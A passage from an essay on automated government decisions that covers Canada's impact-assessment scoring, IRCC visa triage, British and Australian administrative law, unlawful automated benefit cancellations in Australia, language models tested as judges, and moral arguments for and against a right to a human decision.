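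Everything therefore depends on the level, which comes from a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the level:

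| Score | Level | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | little or none |
| 26–50% | II | moderate |
| 51–75% | III | high |
| 76–100% | IV | very high |

Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53 per cent. This puts it at level III, so a human must take the final decision. If the department has consulted widely, kept good audit trails and protected people's data, it may have enough mitigation points to qualify for the 15 per cent deduction. The score then falls to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent. This puts the system at level II, where it may decide without a human, although its decisions affect people as much as before.

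The score also depends on much more than the stakes for the person. The impact section is worth at most 52 points and the section on the type of decision 8, while the data section is worth 55. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision type and no other risk points would reach only 36 per cent, which is level II. No real system would score zero everywhere else, since almost any benefits system uses personal data, but a simple program that takes away someone's income can score lower than a complicated one that does less damage. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score.

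Some systems are exempt from the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the Canada Revenue Agency among the institutions outside the directive. It also excludes software that applies straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, without replacing anyone's judgement. Canada therefore considers whether a decision involves discretion before it considers the stakes. If the rules are clear enough, software may refuse someone a vital benefit without triggering the directive's requirement for a human decision. This may be reasonable when the birth date comes from a reliable register, but a program can apply an age limit correctly and still make the wrong decision if it uses another person's date of birth.

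The directive covers much decision support. It applies to a system that produces a score or recommendation even if a human makes the final decision, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does. It also applies to a system that only summarises the file.

### Software approves, officers refuse

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) also limits automation according to whether a decision favours the applicant. None of its AI tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. In 2018 the department began using statistical models on online visitor visa applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it added a model for all other countries. The models sort applications for officers and automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward ones.

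Applicants for a Canadian visitor visa are assessed on *eligibility*, which includes whether they have enough money and are likely to leave on time, and *admissibility*, which covers security and criminal checks. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that even when software has approved eligibility, an officer assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. Full automation is rarer. Software gives final approval to some electronic travel authorisations, which visa-exempt travellers need before flying to Canada, and gave it to some applicants under the emergency scheme for Ukrainians.

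Automating approvals while leaving refusals to officers makes sense. Wrongly refusing a visa hurts an applicant who may have no practical way to put it right, whereas an applicant who gets a visa too easily has no reason to complain. Automated approvals also need little explanation and give officers more time for doubtful cases. The department's promise to leave refusals to officers goes further than the stakes test requires, because the visa system is at level II, where the directive would not require a human to decide even refusals.

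However, an application that the software does not approve does not get a neutral start. Suppose officers would refuse 100 of 1,000 applications. If software approves the eligibility of 400 easy ones, officers refuse 100 of the remaining 600, or one in six instead of one in ten. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the department's impact assessment, that officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis. This helps protect against automation bias, but an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the software did not classify the file as routine.

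Whether an application counts as routine also depends partly on how officers treated similar people before. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a similar tool for people who want to extend a visit. It uses rules written by officers and others learned from the department's past files. If officers were unduly suspicious of a certain group, a model trained on their decisions could approve fewer of its members automatically. Those not approved automatically would wait longer for an officer, even if all of them were eventually approved. The department says that officers approve most of the applications the tool sends them.

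Delay can do lasting damage when a visa is for a wedding, a birth or a job that starts on a fixed date. The department's assessment rates the visa system's impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only positive findings. Das and colleagues compared this with posts on Reddit, where applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them and how long they would have to wait. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Only about 5 per cent of the roughly 3,200 posts belonged to the groups specific to visitor visas, and people with problems are more likely to post. The posts show how waiting harms applicants, but not how much of the wait the software causes. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports the stronger criticism that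 triage shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal.

The direction test works less well where applicants compete. If software awards a council flat to one family, it in effect refuses it to the next. The test also works less well for partial approvals. A disabled person who asks for ten hours of help a week and gets four is counted as approved, even though most of the request was refused. Finland deals with both problems by waiving its requirement of human reconsideration only when the person gets everything they asked for and nobody else is affected. Even a full approval can hurt the recipient later, if an agency pays a benefit by mistake and then demands the money back.

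### Keeping an open mind, and keeping the power

Most common-law countries have no general statute like section 35a. According to Ferrari Zumbini, British authorities may automate decisions unless a specific rule or an outside obligation, such as human rights law, prevents it. Judges set the limits through two much older doctrines.

The rule against *fettering* prevents an authority from committing itself in advance to one outcome when legislation has given it a choice. In the leading case, Britain's Board of Trade could give companies grants for new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords upheld the refusal, since the Board had considered the company's arguments, but Lord Reid said that anyone exercising a discretion must not "shut his ears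 to an application". Software with a fixed £25 threshold cannot take an unusual argument into account. Using it would probably be lawful as a first step if an official were willing to consider exceptions, but not if the threshold always determined the outcome.

Under the rule against *unauthorised delegation*, anyone given a power by Parliament must exercise it personally unless the law allows otherwise. Courts have long made an exception for government departments. In *Carltona* (1943), a company objected that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that officials may act in a minister's name because ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, and that the minister answers to Parliament for what the officials do.

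It is doubtful that this reasoning extends to software. A minister can question and discipline an official but not a program, and an official can refuse to sign. Software could be seen as only an instrument, like a calculator, so that the official who switches it on makes the decision. This view is convincing when the calculation leaves no discretion, but much less so when the program settles the question that Parliament entrusted to the official.

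Legislatures often avoid the problem by expressly authorising computers to make decisions. Under Britain's Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australian social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Such provisions answer the objection about delegation, but not the one about fettering discretion. If the department head must consider a person's circumstances before deciding, a decision made by a program that doesn't take them into account is still unlawful.

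Without such a provision, it may even be unclear whether there is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer entered information into a system that generated standard letters, but did not see the resulting letter before it went out. The letter told Mr Pintarich that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then said that it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest.

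The Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion. Nobody had concluded that the interest should be waived, so the letter expressed no decision, regardless of how a reader would have understood it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as authorities increasingly took decisions without human mental input. He also worried about the consequences of letting an authority disown a letter like this one.

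The majority's view protects people from machines less than it first seems to. Because a computer's output does not count until someone has thought about it, the citizen in this case could not hold the government to its own letter. The view could also hurt people who want to challenge an automated refusal, since some forms of court review in Australia are available only against a "decision". The case may have limited reach, because the system was built to print letters, not to decide about interest, and the letter did not reflect what the officer intended. But whether someone went through a mental process is a poor test of whether the public can rely on an official act or challenge it in court. Requiring a mental process makes more sense as a condition for exercising discretion lawfully.

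### A discretion that nobody exercised

Australia has since provided a clear example of legislation that requires discretion and software that does not allow for it. Under its *Targeted Compliance Framework*, introduced in 2018, unemployed people must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks in return for benefits. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a valid reason enter a "penalty zone", where they lose a week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' for the second. After the third, they lose the benefit, must wait four weeks and have to apply again.

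An officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If she recorded that there was none, the computer immediately cancelled the benefit. At first this was consistent with the legislation, which said that the authorities "must" impose the penalty in such a case. Finland's rules would in principle allow software to apply a penalty that the law requires once an officer has made the judgment it depends on.

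In April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may", so an officer who had rejected someone's excuse now also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate for that person. The government's explanatory material gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. He may have no good excuse for missing the appointment, but taking away his income could still be pointless or excessive.

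Neither the software nor the officers' procedure changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the resulting benefit cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before the department paused them in July 2024. Another 45 people then lost their benefits automatically under a related provision before the department paused those cancellations in September.

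A human had considered each of the 964 cases. The officer had real authority over the excuse and perhaps used it carefully, but neither she nor anyone else considered whether to cancel. An auditor who checked only whether a human was involved would have missed this problem. To find it, the auditor would have had to compare the questions in the legislation with those the officer answered.

According to the Ombudsman, policy staff at the employment department thought the amendment only described existing practice better, so they saw no need for changes. They also assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment, which they said was "never designed to support automation". The department's quality checks did not detect the error. Parliament had required the department to adopt a framework of digital protections, including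 natural justice and freedom from bias, but more than three years later it had not done so. It had deferred the work after the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier automated debt scheme, to wait for a government-wide policy.

Passing a discretion test at launch is not enough, because changing one word in a statute can make a lawful program unlawful with no change to its code. An extra screen asking the officer whether to cancel would have been a first step, but only if she had the time and information to answer and some freedom to say no. In December 2025 the government announced funding for safeguards on such decisions and for targeted compensation, according to the employment department's notice *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025).

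### Discretion that moves into the design

All of this assumes that one can tell bound decisions from discretionary ones. Ferrari Zumbini doubts that the distinction is still an adequate guide, because automation moves discretion into a program's design and sometimes removes it from the authority entirely. If a city hires a company to plan its bus routes by algorithm and accepts a single plan without seeing alternatives, the company's engineers have in effect made the political choice between short journeys, low costs and wide coverage, perhaps without noticing.

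She proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid, in addition to the older division between bound and discretionary ones. Each class would have its own safeguards. Fully automated decisions would have to be tested particularly strictly beforehand and be easy to challenge afterwards. For hybrid decisions, the authority would have to explain what the software and the official each contributed.

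In 2019 Italy's highest administrative court considered an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools, and accepted that authorities may use algorithms even in discretionary matters if they meet conditions such as transparency. A 2025 law then confined AI in public administration to a supporting role, with a human responsible for the decision. Ferrari Zumbini describes the result as dual discretion. The designers exercise discretion when they choose the parameters, and the official does so when accepting or changing the software's output, so a lawyer who examined only the official's decision would miss the designers' choices.

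But the new classes describe how an authority reaches a decision, not how it should. The visa system and the Australian cancellations are both hybrid, and so is an office where someone approves every recommendation without reading it. The older distinction is still needed to identify what was wrong in Australia, where the law required a judgement that nobody made.

It also matters who turns a discretion into a rule. A parliament may replace individual judgement with a bound decision by legislating that everyone with a certain diagnosis gets a benefit. Voters can read that law, and opponents can attack it. An agency that puts the same rule into its software while the statute still calls for individual judgement has changed the law without authority. Because the decision looks equally bound on the screen in both cases, a discretion test should apply to the legislation rather than the program.

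### If software can weigh a case, may it decide one?

Another objection is that the tests rest on an outdated idea of what software can do. Drafters in 2016 could assume that a computer applied fixed rules and could not judge whether a trader was unreliable or a penalty was excessive, but language models have made that assumption doubtful.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested such a model on judges' work in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and in whether precedent supported or contradicted the lower court's ruling. The human judges responded to the sympathetic portrayal but not much to precedent. The model mainly followed precedent instead, as law students had done before it, and changing its instructions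 did not make it behave more like the judges. Posner and Saran concluded that it was a *formalist*, a judge who follows the legal materials and sets aside other considerations.

A follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a dispute about which state's law governs a car accident. An earlier experiment had put the same dispute to 61 federal judges, some under a fixed rule and some under a more flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. However, the correct result is more debatable under a flexible standard, so some of the judges' supposed errors may have been reasonable disagreement.

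These results do not show that language models cannot exercise discretion. The defendant's appeal to sympathy was legally irrelevant, and a good judge should arguably ignore it. But when legislation says that an officer "may" cancel a benefit, the officer must consider the person's circumstances. A formalist might take them into account because the law requires it, although the experiments did not test this.

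Other research comes closer to open standards. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), by Yonathan Arbel, used more than 10,000 simulated judgements to compare models with people on questions such as whether someone had been negligent. Some models reproduced the patterns in people's answers, including a tendency to give more weight to social norms than to the economic costs and benefits that legal textbooks emphasise. However, Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts changed considerably with the wording of the question and the choice of model. Newer models may well be more consistent, but an agency would have to test this on its own cases. It would also need to test whether the model detects that a document is missing from the file, since the war crimes and car accident experiments supplied complete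 materials.

These findings weaken one argument for the discretion test, that software cannot weigh individual circumstances. The fettering objection is weaker too, since a model that reads free text need not exclude an applicant's arguments the way a £25 threshold does. But a model can be rigid in a different way, because it applies much the same interpretation of a word like "appropriate" to everyone. A thousand officers will interpret the word somewhat differently, and their disagreements can expose a bad interpretation. An update to the model can also change its interpretation for everyone at once.

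Being able to weigh a case does not give someone the authority to decide it. A retired judge might assess the warehouse worker's claim better than the officer, but her opinion would not entitle him to a payment or take one away, because nobody has given her the power to decide. The same is true of a model, however good its judgement. A legislature can give a model that power, as Australia's disability bill originally proposed, but an agency cannot do so by showing that the model scored well on a test.

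## Is a person wronged when no human decides their case?

Suppose a legislature gives software the authority to decide cases, and the software decides them well. The people whose cases it decides might still have a moral complaint. It would have to be that even a correct decision can wrong someone if no human made it, because a complaint that humans make fewer mistakes would disappear as the software improved.

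According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, China, the European Union, the United States and others have endorsed some right to a human decision in AI ethics guidelines. But the American law professor Aziz Huq found that no jurisdiction had given a clear justification for such a right (Huq, *A Right to a Human Decision*, 2020).

The five main moral arguments for involving a human do not all support the same role. A human might *decide* the case, *explain* the decision, or only *answer for the system* that made it. Two cases help to distinguish these roles. In the first, a camera records a car standing for forty minutes in a bay where the driver paid for thirty, and software sends a £70 fine. In the second, which is imaginary, a program estimates from police, health and benefits records that a two-year-old boy is at high risk of serious harm at home, and an order to remove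 him takes effect without any human judging his family's situation. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) describes real systems that only help some American authorities decide where to send social workers after a report of abuse.

### Being heard

The *participation* argument starts from the principle that the state should hear people before it takes something important from them. Hearing someone involves understanding what they say and responding to it, which includes being able to change one's mind. If software can't do this, a person whose case only software considers has not had a hearing, even if they could explain their situation on an online form. The boy's mother used drugs for years but stopped eight months ago, and her sister has since moved in to help. The mother wants someone to understand this, ask about her sister and perhaps reconsider.

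Huq doubts that the law values personal participation for its own sake. Even in American criminal trials, where the right to take part looks strongest, most defendants exercise it by choosing a lawyer to speak for them. Those who represent themselves must follow formal rules they may barely understand. He also doubts that a human decision-maker treats people with more dignity. A welfare officer may rush through the file, dislike the claimant, or make her recount her failings to a stranger who has power over her. He mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. So the wish for a human decision-maker might be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and future generations may not share it.

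The point about lawyers is weak. The right to a lawyer shows that people may send a representative, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to listen, because the lawyer speaks to a judge who can respond. The point about humiliation is better, but it is a reason to let people choose software and hardly a reason to deny the mother a listener. The argument also doesn't depend on whether people feel wronged, since an official can ignore someone without the person noticing.

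The premise about software has held up less well, because a language model can now respond to the mother's statement with questions about her sister and revise its conclusion. If understanding someone means responding appropriately to what they say, a good enough model could understand her. If it also means grasping what it would be like to lose a child, conversational skill is not enough. But anyone who takes the second view has to explain why the extra understanding matters if it never changes what the listener asks or decides.

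Of the three roles, participation supports having a human decide, because a listener without power over the outcome cannot act on what the person says. This applies only to people who have something to say, so a driver who accepts that she overstayed loses nothing if no human decides her case. Participation also requires an explanation beforehand. Popescu Ljungholm (2026) points out in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* that a right to be heard is only formal if the person can't know the basis of the decision.

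### Being judged on one's own case

Another argument is that people deserve a judgement on their own case, not on the statistical class they belong to. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a demanding version of this *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this. A statistical model can't, because it works by comparing and generalising. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive tools in courts draw their authority from patterns in whole populations, whereas the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation to understand the individual.

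The mother's high score means that many children in families with similar records later came to harm. She can reply that her family is different. Huq himself cites a public worry that child-abuse scores don't reflect a parent's effort to turn their life around.

However, humans generalise too. A social worker has reason to worry about a history of addiction only because of what she has seen happen in other families. Software can also use facts about the individual, and officials can rely on group averages, so the contrast between humans and machines is less sharp than it looks. Comparison also matters for fairness, because a judge who could not compare cases could not treat like cases alike. The mother would have a good complaint if another family in the same position kept their child.

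Huq does see one important difference between kinds of evidence, which he explains with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because the odds favour it. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. The friend's evidence is therefore *sensitive* to the truth, unlike the owner's.

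This matters for penalties, because a penalty imposed on insensitive evidence does not deter people who would receive it whatever they did. Huq sees no such problem with statistical evidence for predictions, and adds that deterrence is in any case the state's interest, so its loss gives the individual no complaint. That conclusion does not seem to follow. Someone who would have been penalized whatever she did could not have avoided it by behaving well, and this is surely her complaint as well as the state's.

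The parking camera does well on this test. If the driver had left on time, it would not have photographed her car ten minutes later. The child-protection score may do badly, even though it is a prediction. If the mother's records would look the same whether or not she had stopped taking drugs, the score does not respond to the change she most wants considered.

But the remedy for insensitive evidence is better evidence, so the authority has to find out about this family and be free to depart from the usual pattern when the facts call for it. This is an argument for having a human decide if Binns is right that only a human can attend to a case in the necessary way. A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend, but it supports only a proper inquiry into the individual case, much of which software might one day carry out.

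### Being judged by someone who could be in your place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that those who judge should themselves be liable to judgement, an ideal they call *role-reversibility*. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant, with the neighbour on the jury. Judging then involves the thought "there but for the grace of God", and it becomes a form of self-rule among citizens. Software can't go to prison or lose a child, however well it decides cases, so in their view the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

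Their later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. The arguments in both articles are meant to hold even if machines outperform humans by every practical measure.

The roles often can't realistically be reversed. A judge with a secure salary and a generous pension is unlikely ever to need a disability benefit. A deeper objection is that role-reversibility may be valuable only for its effects. If vulnerable judges are more careful and humane, designers might achieve the same results with software by limiting how severe it can be and letting citizens vote on its rules. A defender can answer that the relationship is valuable in itself because equals are judging one another. This answer is consistent, but it more or less restates the premise of the argument, so it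 will not persuade a reader who does not already find it attractive.

Huq objects that mercy is discretionary by definition, so nobody is entitled to it and the hope of receiving it can't be the basis of a right. This objection isn't decisive. Just as everyone who bought a lottery ticket has a right to be in the draw but no right to win, a defendant with no right to mercy might still have a right to a judge who is capable of it.

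If the argument works, it supports having a human decide, and an explanation from someone else is no substitute. But it probably applies to fewer decisions than the other arguments. Its main example is the criminal jury, where citizens condemn one another. Taking away a woman's child is a similar judgement, since she and everyone she knows will understand it to mean that she is unfit to raise him. A parking fine involves almost no judgement of the driver.

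### Owning the reasons

Many people express their discomfort with automated decisions in terms of *dignity*. The word is vague, but the argument behind it is that respecting a person includes giving her reasons for what one does to her, and that someone must hold those reasons. Whoever holds a reason believes it, acted on it and would have acted differently had it turned out to be false. On this view, software can print reasons but can't hold them. Germany's Constitutional Court drew on a related idea in 2006 when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down hijacked planes, ruling that this would treat the people on board as objects.

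The demand for reasons can't apply to everything. Police officers stop people on the street and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explaining why, and Huq thinks a state that had to justify every act could hardly function. Where people are owed reasons, he argues, automated decisions do have them, because humans had reasons for choosing the program's goal, data and variables before it decided any case. Human decision-makers are not transparent either, and Verfassungsblog (2025) criticises EU technology law for trusting humans while treating machines as unknowable.

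Coglianese compares software to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works. An agency could likewise describe what its algorithm is for and show that it has tested the results.

The thermometer comparison fits the parking camera. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) takes a similar view of a driver filmed going through a red light, who can hardly demand more than a simple description of what happened, even if a computer supplies it. But a thermometer only measures temperature, and the inspector still has to know what temperature is too warm. With a child-protection score, the removal threshold already sets how much risk justifies breaking up a family. The designers' reasons for having the system can't be reasons for removing this particular boy, because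 the designers had never heard of him.

If the aim is only for the mother to understand the decision, the argument supports having a human explain it. A caseworker could do this by going through the factors behind the score with her. But a caseworker who did not reach the result and can't change it is only a spokesperson, and the result stays the same even if the mother refutes one of the reasons. So if someone must also take responsibility for the decision, the argument supports having a human make it.

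### Answering for the result

When a decision goes badly wrong, someone should have to account for it, put it right and perhaps lose their job. Software can't do any of this, and the *responsibility* argument is that a fully automated decision may leave nobody who can.

But someone can be responsible without having decided the case. The law already attributes automated acts to the public authority, and a director who approved a disastrous program can resign over it. Putting a human into every case can even make matters worse. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* explains that workers end up taking the blame for the system's failures. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A social worker who had four minutes to approve a removal may be blamed for a threshold that she did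 not choose.

Answering for a system is different from answering for a case. The director can defend a program that wrongly removes one child in every two hundred, but she can't tell this mother why it removed hers. But the mother lacks someone who owns the reasons, so an objection based on this difference relies on the previous argument. Responsibility alone supports requiring only a human who is answerable for the system and has the power to change or stop it. Even the parking fine requires such a person, because if a faulty clock leads to 3,000 wrong fines, somebody has to notice, switch off the camera and refund the drivers.

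### Would human review reduce the errors?

Huq considers and rejects four justifications for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, participation and reason-giving, the individual's claim to reasoned and individual treatment, and wider harms to society. On accuracy, he points out that American law entitles people to an acceptably low overall risk of error, not to a correct decision in every case. Even criminal trials allow for some wrongful convictions. If software makes fewer errors overall, which he thinks it often does, accuracy is a reason against requiring a human to decide.

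His hardest case is the true story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that people like her should be able to reach a human who will listen to what they know about themselves.

Huq answers that human reviewers introduce errors as well as correcting them. Some of the people who ask for a human will be people the software refused correctly, and wealth and education may be better predictors of who asks than the merits of the case. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* likewise argues that letting students appeal against their individual grades would tend to favour the better-off. Huq also argues that where the law fixes in advance which facts matter, new facts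 can't change the result. And if the software lacks important information, it is better to add it for everyone than to correct one case at a time, which can delay the general repair.

Suppose software refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them wrongly. Half of the 50 ask for a human, as do 100 of the people it refused correctly. If the human reverses 80 per cent of the wrong refusals and 20 per cent of the right ones, 20 people get a benefit they were owed and 20 get one they were not. There are still 50 errors. But leaving 20 people without money for food is much worse than overpaying 20 others, even though each counts as one error. Huq is right that overpayments have victims too if the budget is limited. Still, a benefits agency could reasonably accept more than one overpayment to prevent one wrongful refusal.

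The answer about fixed rules is also weaker than it looks, because a rule can specify exactly which facts matter and still produce the wrong result from a false record. This is roughly what happened to Taylor. Better data would have helped her eventually, but she needed housing in the meantime.

Some objections to automated decisions concern wider harms to society rather than a wrong to the person whose case is decided. Automated decisions are cheap, so a state that no longer needs a human for each one may use its power more often. Software can also concentrate power in organisations with a lot of data and computing capacity, and human discretion may help the law to adapt. Huq sympathises with these concerns but doubts that scattered individuals could address them by each demanding a human. That seems right here. If a city issues ten times as many parking fines because they cost nothing to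 send, its residents may have good reason to object, but the lack of a human decision has not wronged a driver who overstayed.

### A well-calibrated machine instead

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* in place of a human one. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. A complaint would then be about the system. Psyche describes this as a claim to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument, not to a correct result.

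Such a right would be useful, but it does not give the mother what she was asking for. In statistics, a score is *calibrated* if, among people who receive a score of 30 per cent, about 30 per cent turn out to have the predicted outcome. If 30 per cent of all claimants qualify for a benefit, a program that gives every claimant a score of 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information about any of them. Huq means more than this by calibration, and such a program would fail any sensible performance standard. But even an excellent score is mainly a claim about groups. It is also hard for one person to discover from one decision that a system is badly calibrated, so the right would depend on auditors and organisations with access to many cases.

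Huq wrote in 2020 that machines were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element and would remain so for the foreseeable future. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also stresses that he is not calling for immediate or indiscriminate automation. How much risk justifies separating a child from his mother is plainly an ethical question, so by Huq's own account a human would still decide the second case.

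But this limit is technical, and the technology has improved. Language models now give detailed answers to ethical questions and can defend them, even if people disagree about how good the answers are. If inability is the only reason to keep software out of the family court, no reason will remain once the models are good enough. Anyone who thinks the mother would still be owed a human judge needs one of the moral arguments that Huq rejects.

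### Lawful automation and a human who listens

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, ask the narrower question of whether American government agencies may use machine learning under existing law. They conclude that its use can fit comfortably within the usual doctrines, including due process. Coglianese later applied the three *Mathews* factors and argued that automation should pass easily, because it leaves the person's interest unchanged, promises fewer errors and reduces the government's costs.

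He also cites a 2011 study that shows how arbitrary human decisions can be. It looked at the fifteen most active judges hearing disability appeals in one Social Security office. Some granted fewer than 10 per cent of claims and others more than 90 per cent. Claimants assigned to the strictest judges had a hearing before a human but very little chance of success.

This is a strong argument against complacency about human judges, but it also complicates the case for software. Coglianese suggests validating a program by running it alongside officials on randomly selected cases. If the officials disagree with one another that much, matching their decisions is poor evidence that the program is right. Validation would then have to rely mostly on his further suggestion that panels of experts examine the cases where software and officials differ, which would be expensive to do well.

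The application of *Mathews* has a similar weakness. It shows, unsurprisingly, that software would pass if it were accurate and cheap. Danielle Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems combine rule-making with individual decisions but respect the safeguards of neither. A programmer who sets a threshold makes a rule for everyone without public consultation, and each person then gets the result without a hearing. *Mathews* is poorly suited to this problem because it is a test for whether to add one more safeguard to an individual procedure.

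Coglianese accepts that *Mathews* is incomplete because it includes almost nothing about listening or concern. He opposes a right to a human decision because it would keep all the flaws of human judgement for the sake of one virtue. Instead he proposes a right to *human empathy*, meaning a chance to talk to an official who listens and helps. Coglianese and Lehr had already urged officials to keep such opportunities open. Automation might free up time for them, since according to one study US federal employees spend only 2 per cent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

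This would be a real improvement for many claimants. An official with an hour to spare could help the warehouse worker with the damaged spine get the right letter from his psychiatrist. It is much less convincing for the boy's mother, who would be telling her story to a kind person who could do nothing about it. She might reasonably prefer an unsympathetic judge with the power to send her son home. If her story did influence the decision, the official would no longer be there only for empathy.

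### A right that fails in practice

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor, is sceptical for a different reason. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he considers the aims behind Article 22 of the GDPR, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". His discussion outline *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025) explains part of the problem, which is that a single rule for credit, health care, public services and employment will be too general to apply consistently, too detailed to suit every situation, or both. Regulators and courts have applied Article 22 inconsistently. He also argues that adding a human can be counterproductive. In an interview for Oxford Law Faculty's *The algorithmic boss*, he accepted that involving a human can be a sensible first step, but warned that "often it won't work".

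He would rather protect human agency at other points. People affected by a system would help shape it before anyone uses it ("humans before the loop"), be able to challenge individual decisions ("after the loop"), and benefit from regular reviews of its overall effects ("above the loop"). An article from IFOW, a British research institute on the future of work, makes the same case and warns against forcing a human into every step.

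These are good proposals, and parents who have dealt with social services would probably improve a child-protection system if they helped design it. But a right can fail in practice even if the moral claim behind it is sound. If most employers evaded the minimum wage, that would be a reason to enforce it differently, not evidence that workers had no claim to it. The mother could also still want a hearing about her own son, even if she had taken part in every consultation.

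Adams-Prassl also sees a place for human decisions. He objects to a general ban on automation but suggests that the law could prohibit it completely for specific decisions, such as ending someone's employment contract. It would be hard to accept such a ban for dismissals but reject one for the removal of a child.

### The fine and the removal

The lack of a human decision does not seem to wrong the driver who was fined for overstaying by ten minutes. The photograph is good evidence about her own car, the tariff is public, and the fine implies nothing about her character. She is owed a clear statement of what happened and an authority that is accountable for the system.

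Her position changes if she overstayed because a man had collapsed on the pavement and she waited with him for the ambulance. Whether that excuses her is a question of judgement, and the camera has no record of why she stayed, so the participation argument now applies to her too. It also applies if she can't pay and the debt has grown to the point where bailiffs may take her furniture. How much there is to say about her case and how much she stands to lose matter more than the fact that it concerns a parking fine.

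In the mother's case, nearly all the arguments favour having a human decide. She knows things that the records omit, the decision condemns her as a parent, and whoever makes it should be able to tell her, and one day her son, why they thought it necessary. Urgency does little to weaken these arguments, because if the boy is in immediate danger, a duty judge can authorise a removal by telephone and hold a full hearing within days.

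The children in these cases have a claim too. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, judges would leave ten children in homes where they come to serious harm and software would leave six, with no difference in unnecessary removals. Insisting on a human decision would then mean serious harm to four more children for the sake of something owed to their parents. Giving judges the software's estimates might protect some or all of those four, depending on how the judges used them. If it did not help, the parents' claim to a human decision would have to be weighed against the children's safety, and it is hard to believe that the parents' claim should always win. A mother whose son was removed because of a more accurate program's decision would still have been denied something she was owed, even if the authorities were right to use the program.

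## What do human rights treaties require of the decision-maker?

No global human rights treaty gives anyone a right to a human decision. The two main ones, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and its counterpart on economic, social and cultural rights, date from 1966, when hardly anyone expected a machine to decide a legal case. But the treaties do set rules for how authorities decide. If one of those rules already required a human, a moral claim like that of the mother whose son was removed by a program would gain legal force.

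### Must a tribunal consist of people?

Article 14 of the ICCPR entitles people to a fair hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal" when they face a criminal charge or a legal dispute about their rights. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights grants a very similar right. Neither article defines a tribunal as a group of people.

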